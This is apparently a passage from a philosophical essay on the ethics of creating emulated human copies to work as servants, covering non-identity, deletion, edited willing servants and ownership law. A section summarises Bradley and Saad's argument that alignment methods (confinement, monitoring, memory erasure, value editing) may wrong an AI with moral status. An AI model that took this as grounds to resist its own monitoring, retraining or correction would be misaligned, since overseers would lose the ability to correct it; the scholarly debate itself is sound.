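Some copies might be in the slave child's position. Suppose the only computer that can run Ana's scan belongs to a firm that never releases its copies. Ana can send the scan there or wipe it, so her copy can have only a life of servitude or no life. If she sends it, she is like the couple. She may still have done wrong, but the comparative account can't explain why.

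Kavka traced the wrong to how the couple used their power to create. He extended Kant's rule against treating people merely as means to forbid also treating the creation of a person merely as a means. Farmers who wanted children to help with the harvest did not usually break this rule, because they also loved their children and expected them to have lives of their own. Ana's plan includes nothing for the copy's sake. She makes it when the accounts are due and has no use for it once they are done.

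Later writers turned this thought into a test of fairness, under which the maker must not treat the new person worse than people who already exist. Copying makes the comparison unusually exact. Ana can ask what the firm would have to pay her to do the year's work herself, with no evenings at home and death at the end. Probably no sum would be enough. The firm gets this work for the price of electricity only because the copy could not bargain before it existed.

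A different reply appeals to rights. The philosopher James Woodward describes a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a plane ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the agent has saved Smith's life, but he has still violated Smith's rights. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, find a parallel in negligence law. Someone who carelessly pollutes a water supply is liable to the people who later fall ill, including those not yet born at the time. If someone can wrong you while making you better off, and can do so before you exist, then Ana can wrong her copy by sending the scan to the firm.

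Parfit objected that people may in effect waive such rights. A surgeon who opens an unconscious patient's chest to save her life has technically violated a right, but we assume the patient would agree, and the slave child is likewise glad to be alive. Hurley and Weinberg answer that being glad afterwards shows only that the victim is better off existing, given the wrong, not that he gave up his claim. The objection is weaker still for copies, because once a copy is awake and can answer, nobody has to guess whether it consents.

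Appeals to rights can also condemn too much. Imagine an enslaved couple with no hope of escape, whose child is sure to be born a slave. If every child has a right not to be born into slavery, the couple seem to do wrong by having one, but few people would tell them so. A similar case could arise among copies. Suppose Ana's copy, lonely and unable to leave, starts a second copy for company. The second wakes into the same servitude, remembering the first's loneliness as its own. It would be harsh to accuse the first copy of enslaving the second. It is better to say that each has a right against whoever holds it captive, and that the firm is violating both rights. This excuses Ana less than it might seem, because she was neither captive nor lonely when she let the firm copy her.

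Other philosophers define harm without comparing how someone fares with how they would otherwise have fared. Seana Shiffrin gives the example of a gold bar that falls from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head. It harms you even though it leaves you richer overall. Elizabeth Harman counts an act as harming someone if it causes a bad state such as pain, discomfort, disease or death, whether or not the person would have been better off without it. By this standard every parent harms every child, since everyone feels pain and eventually dies. Calling something a harm therefore only shows that it needs a justification. A parent can justify the harm by pointing to a whole life lived for the child's own sake, while Ana's justification is getting her tax return done.

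These accounts work better for suffering than for servitude. Bonnie Steinbock proposes a "decent minimum" that a life must promise, including pleasure, learning and relationships. A copy left alone with its ledgers falls below this minimum. But the firm could provide a pleasant simulated office, evening classes and friendly colleagues, and still not let the copy leave. The copy's life would then meet Steinbock's minimum, so its complaint about being confined would have to rest on its rights or on the unfairness of the bargain.

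The last reply is that the couple made the world worse, even if they wronged no one. This works when a maker can choose between a free copy and a servant, since a welfare of 40 is better than 10, whoever the copies are. It fails in the case we need it for, where the choice is between a serving copy and none. Adding up everyone's welfare then favours the servant, because 10 is more than 0. And if the same money would run either 1,000 serving copies or 200 free ones, the totals are 10,000 and 8,000, so by this reasoning Ana should fill the firm with servants.

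Changing the arithmetic creates new problems. Going by average welfare would forbid making the servant, but if everyone else scores 50, it would also forbid making a free copy at 40. Another proposal counts a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some critical level, such as 20. A serving copy at 10 then counts as −10, which seems right. But a copy at −5, whose life is worse than nothing, counts as −25, while three serving copies count as −30. The proposal therefore implies that we should make the one copy that would be better off never existing rather than the three serving copies. Even an impersonal view without this flaw would imply only that the world is worse, which isn't the copy's complaint.

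### A home that somebody else lives in

The slave child has never known anything but slavery, whereas Ana's copy wakes up expecting to continue Ana's life. It plans to finish a novel, cook dinner and call its mother on Sunday. Within an hour, it learns that the original Ana will do these things instead.

Hanson describes such a division for an emulated contract lawyer who is considering having herself copied. The original keeps her spouse, her job and anything else that only one of them can have, and the copy starts from scratch. He thinks she might agree if the copy would find its life "worth living" and would think it better to have existed than not. He is forecasting what some people would accept, but this comparison uses the clinic's baseline and leaves out what the copy will remember having.

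Suppose first that the copy is a new person. Then nobody has taken Ana's flat from it, because the flat was never its own. It still grieves for the flat, and the grief hurts as much as if it had lived there. The scores already include this grief. If Ana's own year scores 50, the free copy's year might score 40, because it has to find somewhere else to live and get used to being a stranger to people it loves.

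The non-identity defence works fairly well for this loss of 10 points. A being with Ana's memories will miss Ana's life if Ana is still living it, so some of the grief comes with being a copy of her at all. David Wasserman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on children with unavoidable impairments, suggests that such a burden may be a "perfectly acceptable price to pay" for a life one could not have without it. A free copy could reasonably see its grief that way. But servitude takes away another 30 points, and the copy could have existed without that loss.

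A maker can also add to the grief or reduce it. Ana could split her savings with the copy and tell her mother about it. She can't promise it her partner, because he may not want two Anas, and the copy's love for him gives it no claim on him. The clinic adds to the grief if it forbids contact or won't slow the copy down for a call from Ana's mother.

Suppose that the copy is a continuation of Ana. A writer on the blog Cold Takes holds this sort of view. He says that he would be all of his copies in one sense and none of them in another, and that he would care about them as he normally cares about his future selves. Someone who thinks of copies this way will compare the copy's life with its life before 1 March, not with an empty baseline. Like a kidnapped person, the copy was free in February, at 50, until somebody locked it in an office on 1 March and reduced it to 10.

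Lewis's view, on which two women shared Ana's past, has the same result. The clinic can hardly take credit for the existence of a woman who had a childhood decades before it opened, even though there would have been only one woman without the scan.

The defence is strongest if Ana died in the scanner and the copy is Ana, because the clinic has then saved her life. But saving someone's life doesn't entitle the rescuer to do whatever he likes with her. A sailor who pulls a drowning woman out of the sea may ask her to pay for his ruined coat, but he may not keep her below deck mending nets for a year and then throw her back, even though she would have lived a year longer than she would have without him.

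### Is deletion a small loss or a killing?

The clinic plans to delete Ana's copy after a year. It could argue that deletion was always part of the arrangement, and that a year of life with a painless end is better than no life. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, saw no good reason to think that never existing is better than living and then dying painlessly. That may be true when comparing a whole life with no life, but on the last day of the job, the clinic is choosing between deleting the copy and letting it go on living.

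Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss the package defence using a robot with a humanlike mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run. After two years its owner would prefer to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be thankful for the time it has had. They compare this with a couple who have a son on the understanding that they will support him for as long as they please. On his ninth birthday they decide they would like a boat, and because they can't easily find anyone else to care for him, they kill him painlessly. Killing him is still murder, even though he had eight happy years he would not otherwise have had. In having a child, the parents took on a responsibility they could not cancel later, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think that making a humanlike mind is about as serious and irrevocable.

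Hanson would say that the boy is a poor comparison, because nobody is left with his memories when he dies, whereas somebody still has nearly all the memories of a copy that ends soon after it was made. Reason's review quotes him as saying that deleting a copy a few hours old could usually count as "a rather small loss". In 1994 he compared it to being too drunk to remember a party. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expects emulations to make copies at the start of a workday and end them by its close, often after a single hour's task. He thinks they will see ending such a copy as choosing not to remember a part of themselves.

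Hanson's argument, which Nintil (2016), a blog, redraws as diagrams, starts with a case in which you go to a party and forget it. It moves to one in which an emulation makes a copy, which does some work and ends while the original carries on. Hanson links the two with a case in which the original sleeps while the copy works. When the original wakes, it has lost a stretch of time, just like the person who forgot the party. If nobody died at the party, it seems that nobody died here either. Nintil replies that the linking case covers two different stories, one in which a single person goes somewhere and forgets it, and another in which one line of experience stops for good and a second, which was paused, starts again.

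The strength of this reply depends on one's view of identity. If only memory and character matter, the two stories end the same way, with a person who remembers everything up to the morning and nothing after it. If the continuing brain or body matters, the stories differ, because the drunk's brain survives the party. On either view, Hanson's prediction that copies will think like him is weak evidence that he is right, because he expects people who hold his view to multiply by accepting jobs that others refuse, and they would multiply just as fast if the view were false.

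On the other side, *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes making a copy and later turning it off as "in a sense killing a person". Hanson remarks that emulated soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death. Exolymph (2016) replies that going back to an earlier copy isn't the same as continuing to live.

The two sides are measuring different things. Hanson counts the past experiences that nobody will remember, while most philosophers who think that death harms the one who dies count the good future it takes away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) calls this second view the deprivationist defence, which philosophers developed in answer to Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us. A copy that ends after an hour has lost an hour by Hanson's measure, but it may have lost forty years by the deprivationist's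 if somebody could have let it live that long.

### From an hour to a year

Suppose Ana's copy wakes, checks one tax return and ends an hour later. Hanson's verdict is attractive here, because Ana has forgotten most of the hours she has lived, and she can still look after nearly everything the copy cared about when it woke. If ending the copy is a killing like any other, then someone who makes eight such copies a day, 250 days a year, kills 2,000 people a year, which is hard to believe if every copy was content to end.

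At the fifty-fifth minute, Ana's copy might say that it has changed its mind and wants to live. By Hanson's measure, only fifty-five minutes are at stake, whether the copy is begging or humming. But someone who begs not to forget a party will still wake up the next morning, perhaps annoyed. The copy is asking for a next morning of its own, and knowing that Ana will have one doesn't give it that.

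After some months, the backward measure also begins to count against deletion. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) varies how much is lost in what Sandberg called a partial death. Shriya, an AI person, dies in a parachute accident and is restored from a five-month-old backup, losing her knitting course and much else. If the backup were ten years old, she would have lost far more, and if it dated from when she was five, the accident would be much more like an ordinary death.

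By the end of its year, Ana's copy may have made a friend at the clinic, given up a religion or got over Ana's partner, and nobody else would remember any of it. It is no longer plausible to call this a small loss, and Hanson's remark doesn't commit him to calling it one, since it concerned copies a few hours old. Calling it a large loss also raises a problem. Schwitzgebel asks whom firefighters should save if they can reach either two humans or two AI people with seven-month-old backups, and suspects they should save the humans. Many people would likewise save a technician before the copy, because part of the copy would survive in Ana. But this shows only that the technician has more to lose. A firefighter may also save a child before a man of ninety, and that doesn't make it permissible to kill the man once he has finished the accounts.

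If deleting a copy is worse the older it is, a clinic might try to reduce the wrong by deleting its copies young. A year's bookkeeping takes about 2,000 hours, so the clinic could use 2,000 copies for an hour each. If deleting an hour-old copy is a thousandth as bad as killing a person, this is as bad as two killings, and the clinic would do better to delete one copy after a year. If it is a ten-thousandth as bad, the total is a fifth of a killing. Nobody knows how to choose between these figures. But each of the 2,000 copies would wake up planning Ana's dinner and find out that it had an hour to live, whereas a copy that worked all year would find out only once that the dinner wasn't its own.

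## Is servitude wrong if the copy is glad to serve?

Ana's copy dislikes keeping the ledgers because it would rather cook dinner or finish its novel. If the clinic could edit an emulation as well as run one, it might delete those wishes or add a love of bookkeeping strong enough to outweigh them. The copy would then happily keep the accounts and never ask to leave. It would be a willing servant, meaning a being that someone has made or altered so that it wants to serve.

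### The case for willing servants

Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, argues that someone could make a person who wants to serve without wronging that person. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people to order out of flesh or metal, and asks which buttons it would be wrong to press. One button makes an ordinary baby from two people's DNA, which seems no worse than existing fertility treatment. Another makes someone who dislikes tobacco or takes unusual pleasure in mathematics. Parents try hard to give their children such tastes, so it would be odd to object only because the machine supplies them sooner. Later buttons make a person who longs to cure cancer and a person who is happiest when helping others. The last buttons make people who enjoy clean laundry as much as we enjoy a good meal. Petersen can't find a point at which pressing the next button becomes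 wrong.

One objection is that the launderer's desires belong to whoever installed them. Petersen answers that none of us chose our basic desires either. Evolution made us like sugar, yet we still think a woman eating cake is following her own desires. He also imagines a far future in which natural selection has produced people who want above all to help others. They would be as free as we are. If the Person-o-Matic made a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them, the duplicate would think and choose in the same way, so it is hard to see how it could be less free. A launderer could also reason itself out of doing laundry, as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating.

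Petersen doesn't think that Kant's rule against using people merely as means forbids willing servitude, because the launderer pursues an end of its own while it serves ours. He answers the objection that laundry is a poor thing to spend a life on by appealing to Mill's test, which ranks one pleasure above another if someone who has tried both would prefer it. The launderer might try Shakespeare and still prefer laundry.

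In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) argues that forcing a robot to keep doing laundry after it tired of the work would be slavery. By servitude he means willing service that the robot may give up. His 2011 paper adds that it would be wrong to create people who crave tasks that are dangerous for them, which seems to rule out a copy that looks forward to its own deletion. He also thinks that if nudity became fashionable and the laundry ran out, we would owe the robot some unnecessarily dirty clothes to wash. By the same reasoning, a clinic that gave Ana's copy a passion for ledgers would have to find it more ledgers in April.

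A commentary from IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarises Petersen's argument. Its premises are that, other things being equal, it isn't wrong for people to have their deepest desires satisfied, that someone could create a person whose deepest desire was to serve us, and that we could give that person the chance to do so. The conclusion is that it isn't wrong to create such a person. In this short form the conclusion doesn't follow. Letting someone who longs to do laundry do it may be kind, but that doesn't show it was right to give them the longing. A kidnapper who hypnotised his victim into loving the cellar could also say that he was satisfying her deepest desire. Petersen needs the row of buttons to show that creating the desire was permissible too, and the people those buttons make had no earlier desires.

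### Objections that happiness doesn't answer

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that making a willing servant damages its autonomy, or ability to govern itself, even if it is happy and free to leave. He considers a servant whose only desires are to serve. It wants to vacuum because somebody else wants a clean room, and to cook because somebody else is hungry. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see but, unlike the servant, still has some wishes of her own.

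Petersen points out that breeders designed retrievers to fetch, and a retriever plainly wants to fetch for itself. Bales replies that a Labrador has plenty of other desires, and often wants to go on fetching after its owner has had enough. This suggests a distinction between copies that want to do the work and copies that want to please. If the clinic gives Ana's copy a passion for bookkeeping, the copy has an interest of its own and might tidy a chess club's accounts for fun, but a copy with a passion for pleasing Ana can't know what it wants until it finds out what she wants. Bales objects to both edits because the clinic chose each desire in order to get work out of the copy. The copy that lives to please has also lost any wishes that don't depend on Ana's.

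He accepts that ordinary people have some desires they can't get rid of, such as hunger. But they can revise or drop many others, while a pure servant can't revise or drop any. An edited copy of Ana would be less extreme, because it would start with all her other desires. If the clinic only adds a love of ledgers, the copy will still want to call its mother on Sunday and will mind if it can't. To leave the copy with no reason to go, the clinic would have to remove its affection for its mother and for Ana's partner, along with its desires about the novel and the dinner. The copy would then have Ana's bookkeeping skills but very little else of hers.

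Petersen can still appeal to the non-identity problem, since a servant with different desires might have been a different person. Bales answers, much as Woodward does, that people can wrong us without making us worse off. For example, a husband may wrong his wife in this way when he changes her restaurant order behind her back.

Chomanski grants that a designed servant might be fully autonomous and that everyone might benefit, but he argues that its designers would still show the vice of manipulativeness, because they are too ready to arrange someone else's choices to suit themselves. Good parents also influence their children's choices, but they know when to stop, whereas the designers try to settle the servant's choices before it can have a view. The vice is plainer in the clinic than in someone who orders a launderer. The clinic has a record of what Ana wants and edits it because it is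 inconvenient, while the person ordering a launderer has nobody's wishes to get around. *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial…* argues that the wrongness of making such servants isn't reason enough to make it a crime.

Schwitzgebel and Garza proposed that designers should give any AI with human moral status a proper appreciation of its own worth. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, defends this policy with the example of a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel, which offers diners parts of its body and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. The cow gets what it wants, but it is mistaken about what its life is worth. He argues that if we ought to respect every other person, it would be odd not to respect ourselves too. He imagines someone who sees a train full of passengers in a mirror and respects them all until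 he recognises one of them as himself.

Petersen compares willing servants to people who choose humble jobs. Schwitzgebel agrees that such a choice can be self-respecting. He describes Cam, who has cleaned up in a university cafeteria since graduating there in the 1980s. Cam spends his evenings reading and his weekends riding a motorcycle through the desert. A robot might choose a similar life for similar reasons, but it would quit if conditions became bad, and it wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it. The objection therefore applies to making a bookkeeper who would put up with anything, not to making one who is happy in the job.

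Even if nobody mistreats the copy, this readiness makes its safety depend entirely on other people's goodwill, and some philosophers think that this dependence is itself a wrong. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit say that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel without anyone's permission. Bales draws on Joseph Raz's related view that autonomy is partly about the proper relations between people, and that coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's.

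Making the servant happier doesn't answer this objection, which is about the master's power. The master would have to give up that power. Petersen's launderer partly escapes the objection because it can leave, but Ana's copy is more exposed to its master's power than any human servant. If it tired of ledgers after six months, the technician could restore its enthusiasm within hours. Petersen says that a servant who changes its mind must be free to stop, but that freedom is useless if the clinic can change the copy's mind back.

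### Shaping a tool and shaping a person

AI developers test, confine, monitor and adjust their systems to align the systems' goals with what people want. This seems harmless when the system is only a tool. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) ask what the same methods would do to a being with moral status, using a brain emulation as their example.

An imaginary company called OpenMind builds their emulation, Emma, in 2080. It averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers instead of copying one person, and the result is so incoherent that producing a stable mind takes millions of subjective years of trial and error. The company then stages escapes and bereavements to see what Emma will do. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. By the end she holds the values OpenMind wants, and they feel to her like her own.

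Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that OpenMind may have done her, and present each as a challenge that a developer would have to answer. Some apply to a human copy only if its maker does more than the clinic told Ana it would do.

| Possible wrong | Does it apply to a copy of Ana? |
|---|---|
| Creation | Yes, if the clinic makes the copy only for its work, though the copy avoids Emma's millions of years of training. |
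| Destruction | Yes, when the clinic deletes the copy or discards versions that refuse. |
| Suffering | Only if the work or isolation distresses the copy, or the clinic uses distress to train it. |
| Deception | Only if the clinic lies, for instance by making the copy believe each morning that it is just back from a holiday. |
| Brainwashing | Only if the clinic manipulates the copy's desires or beliefs. |
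| Surveillance | Only if the clinic monitors the copy's thoughts or watches it constantly. |
| Exploitation | Yes, if the copy works unpaid and has no other job to go to, even if it likes the work. |
| Confinement | Yes, whenever the copy can't leave. |
| Stunting | Only if the clinic limits an ability, such as the ability to question its own values. |
| Disenfranchisement | Yes, wherever the law denies copies a vote, property or contracts. |

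Five of these wrongs apply to Ana's plan as it stands: creation, destruction, exploitation, confinement and, unless the law changes, disenfranchisement. Making the copy love its work would remove none of them, and would add brainwashing if the edit changes someone who already exists. It might also add surveillance, to check that the edit still works, and stunting, to stop the copy from reasoning its way to a different view of its work.

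Bradley and Saad consider whether OpenMind could escape blame by making Emma a willing servant. They argue that she can't come into existence already devoted to her work, because OpenMind has to train the devotion into her. OpenMind also can't rely on her consent, since she couldn't have consented beforehand to the process that produced it. Giving her a great deal of pleasure wouldn't erase the wrongs either. They borrow Schwitzgebel's example that he couldn't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported her pay rise.

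Emma starts with hardly any desires, while Ana's copy starts with the desires of an adult. So the clinic would have less training to do than OpenMind, but more desires to overwrite.

### Changing someone or making someone

Petersen's launderer has wanted clean laundry for as long as it has existed. Petersen limits his thesis to servants like this, and says that giving an existing person servile desires against her will is "uncontroversially wrong". His defence can therefore cover an edited copy only if the edit creates a new person rather than changing an existing one.

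Suppose the copy wakes on 1 March, looks at the ledgers and refuses. The technician pauses it, edits it overnight and restarts it, and it then asks for the ledgers. Bales discusses a similar case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is less industrious but thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her into a psychological twin of Ann. Most people would say that Beth, unlike Ann, has lost some autonomy. Petersen's argument from duplicates may show that Beth is as free as Ann from then on, but she still has a complaint about what the dean did.

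The clinic can't defend its edit by saying it was so thorough that the copy who refused no longer exists and the cheerful bookkeeper is a new person who never wanted anything else. In that case, the clinic killed the copy who refused and put a servant in its place. If that copy did survive the edit, the clinic brainwashed it. The clinic could instead leave the copy who refused running and edit a duplicate before starting it. That would not overwrite the first copy, but it is unclear whether the edit would change anyone else's mind.

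The same uncertainty arises before the first waking, when the clinic has only a scan on a disk. If the copy is a new person whose life begins when the emulation starts, it hasn't wanted anything yet, and the edit seems to meet Petersen's condition. If the copy is a continuation of Ana, it already had desires when it lay down in the scanner, and the clinic changed them before it woke, as a surgeon might alter a patient's desires under anaesthetic. On Lewis's view, the edit is also brainwashing, because the woman who wakes at the clinic was already there when the scan began.

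Even if the copy is new, it may have a complaint that a robot programmed to do laundry lacks. Petersen denies that such a robot has lost anything, even if an engineer could have programmed the same body to sculpt. A loss would mean that the robot existed before anyone programmed it and that taking apart a blank body would harm it. It is equally hard to believe that wiping an unused scan kills anyone.

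But a scan already contains a whole character, and adding one passion leaves nearly all of it in place. So this copy, like the child from the frozen embryo, could have had a different life, one in which it woke with its own desires. Petersen accepts that it is wrong to engineer a particular person into a less fulfilling life than she would have had. The clinic could weaken this objection by removing so much of Ana that the edited and unedited copies would be different people, but it would be odd if removing more of her made the clinic less blameworthy.

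One of Petersen's replies also works better for robots than for copies. Critics say that if designing willing robots is permissible, so is designing willing humans, such as the servile Delta caste in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He answers that if humans have a natural way of flourishing, it may be wrong to engineer them away from it, whereas robots have no such nature. Ana's copy has a human mind, so by the same reasoning it may be wrong to engineer the copy away from human flourishing.

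In practice, the clinic might have to wake copies of Ana to design its edit. A technician could hardly tell from a file describing billions of neurons which changes would make her love ledgers. He would have to try a change, run the result, see how it behaved and try again, much as OpenMind does with Emma. Each trial version that still wanted to go home would be a copy with Ana's aims, and he would stop it because of them. Even if the finished servant never refused, the clinic would have designed it by studying copies that did.

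The finished copy would also remember being Ana. It might recall grumbling about the accounts every January and wonder why it had. The clinic would have to leave it puzzled or falsify the memories too.

### Four willing copies

Servitude is easiest to defend when the copy is unedited and enjoys the work. Suppose Ana loves bookkeeping and her copy does too. That love developed over decades in which nobody was planning to employ the copy, and the copy is as ready to complain as Ana is. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that a person chooses a humble job freely only after a childhood in which they could explore and reject values. The copy's values came from such a childhood, whether or not it was strictly the copy's own. The objections to designing servants therefore don't apply. It is still wrong to deny the copy pay, prevent it from leaving and delete it, but without those wrongs it is a person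 with a job it likes.

A copy that the clinic picks from many for its docility is a harder case. Nobody has altered it, and its meekness is as much its own as anyone's temper. But being docile isn't the same as liking the work. A firm can match someone to a job by looking for the person who most enjoys ledgers, but if it looks for the person least able to say no, it is choosing someone it can mistreat. Chomanski's worry about manipulative makers applies here too, although this maker found the weakness rather than creating it. A right to leave does little to protect a copy that will hardly ever use it, so somebody more assertive should negotiate its terms.

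It also matters whether the clinic selects candidates before or after copying them. A clinic that chooses among a thousand people before scanning anyone can send the other 999 home, but one that runs a thousand copies and keeps the meekest has to house the rest. Deleting them would be a far greater wrong than hiring a meek bookkeeper.

Editing a copy before it first wakes, to make it willing to serve, is worse than choosing a docile one. The edit can be seen, most favourably to the clinic, as like ordering a launderer designed to want the work or, least favourably, as like rewriting a patient's mind under anaesthetic. Petersen defends ordering the launderer, though he admits it sometimes feels "ethically fishy" to him. He says people who stand to gain from willing servants should correct for their bias with a wide margin for error. A clinic that followed this advice would leave the scan unedited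 and ask the copy what it wanted.

Some edits before waking would be defensible. If Ana is terrified of enclosed spaces, the clinic might remove the phobia to spare her copy a dreadful first hour. Bales suspects that a maker can choose someone's goals without damaging their autonomy if the goals are chosen for that person's flourishing and leave plenty of freedom in how to pursue them. Giving the copy a love of bookkeeping because Ana needs her accounts done fails this test, since the goal is chosen for Ana's benefit.

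Editing a copy after it has refused is the worst of the four, and both Petersen and his critics condemn it. It is also hard to remedy. Suppose an inspector finds out what the clinic did, and the copy begs her not to change it back. If it is the same person who refused, restoring its old desires would be like waking someone from hypnosis, but if it is a new person, she would be repeating the clinic's offence. She could move it to a computer that the clinic doesn't control and show it a recording of its refusal. If it still wants the ledgers after that, taking them away would only make it miserable, and she should probably let it keep them, with wages and a way to leave.

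## Can anyone own a copy?

If the inspector moves the copy to another computer, the clinic may accuse her of theft. The clinic paid for the scanner and the electricity, its engineers built the emulation, and it has a contract with Ana. It would have a good case against anyone who stole its accounting software. Whether it has a case against the inspector depends on which powers an owner would have over a copy, and on whether anyone can rightfully have those powers over a person.

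### Six rights over a copy

Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* treats control over someone's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, and says we call people slaves when somebody else owns all three. Free people give up some of this control too. An employee takes instructions during working hours and pays part of her income in tax. Slaves' positions also varied. In the cities of the American South, owners often took only a fixed payment plus a share of what a slave earned.

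Whoever runs an emulation can also edit, duplicate and delete it. Slaveholders could kill the people they enslaved, but they couldn't rewrite their wishes or produce a second worker with the same skills within hours.

| Right | What an ordinary employer has | What an owner of Ana's copy would have |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | None. The employer can dismiss her but not hurt her. | Isolation, threats and control over how fast time passes |
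| Actions | Instructions during working hours, until she resigns | Instructions at any hour, with no resignation |
| Income | Whatever her work earns beyond her wages | Everything her work earns |
| Editing | None, beyond training and persuasion | Her desires, memories and abilities |
| Duplication | None | As many copies as there are computers to run them |
| Deletion | None | At any time |

These rights are hard to separate in practice. If a law gave the copy all its income but let the clinic delete the copy, the clinic could charge it that whole income for another month of life. The right to edit gives the owner just as much power, because an owner who can make the copy want to obey doesn't need to hurt it. So a law that took away the clinic's control over the copy's pain, actions and income would achieve little if the clinic could still edit and delete the copy.

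### The computer, the file and the person

The clinic owns the computer, so it can ask to have it back, but it has to let the copy move to another computer first. A hospital owns its ventilators, and that doesn't justify a doctor in unplugging a patient over an unpaid bill.

Sandberg goes further in a passage Chomanski quotes, saying that emulations should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. He also suggests encrypting the emulation or running it on tamper-resistant hardware, which would make it harder for a host to read or alter the copy's mind. The comparison with a body isn't exact, since the copy could move to a new computer and not miss the old one. But until it moves, whoever controls the machine has more power over the copy than a jailer has over a prisoner.

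Stored files are harder to classify. The clinic's disk holds the scan from 1 March and, if the technician pauses the copy overnight, a file recording the copy's state that evening. The two files look much alike, and running either would wake someone up. But wiping the evening file kills someone who stopped work expecting to start again in the morning, while wiping the March scan kills nobody, though the copy may lose a backup. So the clinic can't claim everything on its disk as its data, and anyone who buys its old disks would need to know which files are paused people.

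### Who can claim what

The clinic's engineers might say that they own the copy because they made it. John Locke argued that people own themselves and therefore their labour, and can come to own things by working on them. But if this applied to making people, parents would own their children, and fertility doctors might own a share. Fertility doctors charge a fee instead, and the clinic can do the same for the scan. Locke's argument gives the copy a better claim to the ledger work than the clinic has, because the copy does that work.

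Ana might want a share of the copy's earnings too, since she spent years learning bookkeeping and the copy woke up knowing it. But the copy remembers the evening classes, and on Lewis's view of identity it attended them. Even if it didn't, teachers give people skills without getting a share of their future wages. Ana has a better complaint if the copy takes her clients, who came because of a reputation that she and the copy both remember earning. The two could divide the clients, as partners do when a firm breaks up.

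Ana's strongest claim is to the scan itself, because it is information about her, including her passwords, her medical history and what she really thinks of her sister. She can reasonably forbid the clinic to sell it, study it or start a second copy from it. The running copy knows all her secrets, but that doesn't entitle her to have it deleted. Her former husband would know many of them too, and she could at most ask him to keep them private.

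The copy has the same kind of claim to its own records. By the end of its year, its backups record a life that Ana never lived, and she has no more right to look through them than through a friend's diary. The March scan contains the copy's secrets as well as hers, so arguably both should have to agree before anyone runs it again. If there were a thousand copies and each had a veto, probably nobody would ever run the scan again. That seems acceptable, because refusing to make another copy takes nothing from anyone who exists.

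An employer's claim comes from a contract. If a bakery pays the clinic for the copy's work, the two businesses can divide money and machines as they like, but the clinic can't sell rights over the copy that the clinic never had. If the bakery hires the copy directly, it gets the finished accounts and some say over how the copy spends its working day, as employers normally do.

Contracts can still do great harm if the law doesn't recognise the copy. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin discuss *Upload*, an Amazon comedy about a company, Horizen, that hosts the minds of the dead. In the show, Nathan accepts Horizen's terms while dying on a hospital gurney. Afterwards his girlfriend, who holds the account, controls what he buys, wears and eats, and both she and Horizen can delete him.

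Marinotti and Lubin say that Californian courts will refuse to enforce a take-it-or-leave-it contract only if its terms are also harsh or one-sided. If Nathan isn't a legal person, his mistreatment doesn't count as harshness, and he can't sue when Horizen breaks its own terms. Copyright law could also leave him without rights to his own writing. In 2020 a court in Shenzhen gave Tencent the rights to stories produced by its AI system, Dreamwriter. A court that treated Nathan like Dreamwriter would give his writing to Horizen. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, so in America his writing might belong to nobody. Either way, a company could hold an author captive without anyone having voted to legalize slavery.

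### Digital twins of people who have left

Employers have started keeping digital twins of former staff. In 2026 ECNS reported that a gaming media company in Shandong, China, was still using a man's twin, with his consent, to answer routine questions, organise spreadsheets and send calendar invitations after he resigned. The method goes back to colleague.skill, a program that Zhou Tianyi of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in four hours and released on 30 March. Users upload a colleague's chat logs, reports and other documents, and the program makes an AI agent that imitates how the colleague works and writes. Within days of the program going viral, product manager Deng Xiaoxian built an "anti-distillation" tool, which removes the useful knowledge from a worker's documents but leaves them looking professional enough to hand over.

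If the twin has no moral status, only the person it imitates has a claim against the employer, and nobody has settled how strong that claim is. Brennan (2026), in *AI ‘digital Twins’ In The Workplace*, places a twin between personal data, skills and intellectual property, and says very few British employment contracts mention twins. She thinks an employee who refuses to help make one is unlikely to be in fundamental breach of contract unless the contract clearly requires it. The Canadian law firm Gowling WLG, in an article on Mondaq, says employers generally own the work their staff produce, but a former employee might argue that the twin exploits his professional persona. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor quoted by ECNS, distinguishes data about the work, which a company may own, from abilities that someone has built up over years. On that view, a firm could own the departed bookkeeper's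 spreadsheets but not necessarily her judgement about which clients to trust.

### What a court would have to decide

International law defines slavery without requiring legal ownership. The United Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1955), which amended a 1926 treaty, defines it as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Allain's *Slavery Convention* explains that international courts apply this definition even where the law forbids owning people. Otherwise a trafficker could escape by arguing that he didn't legally own his victim. In 2016 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights interpreted these powers as control over someone who has lost much of their liberty, with the intent to exploit them through use, management, profit or transfer.

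Under this interpretation, the words "any or all" don't turn every employer who gives orders into a slaveholder, but the clinic can't avoid the definition by saying it only licenses the copy. If the copy is a person in the treaty's sense, the clinic's plan fits the definition closely. The treaty's definition of slave trading also includes every act of trade or transport in slaves, so sending a paused copy's file to a buyer could qualify.

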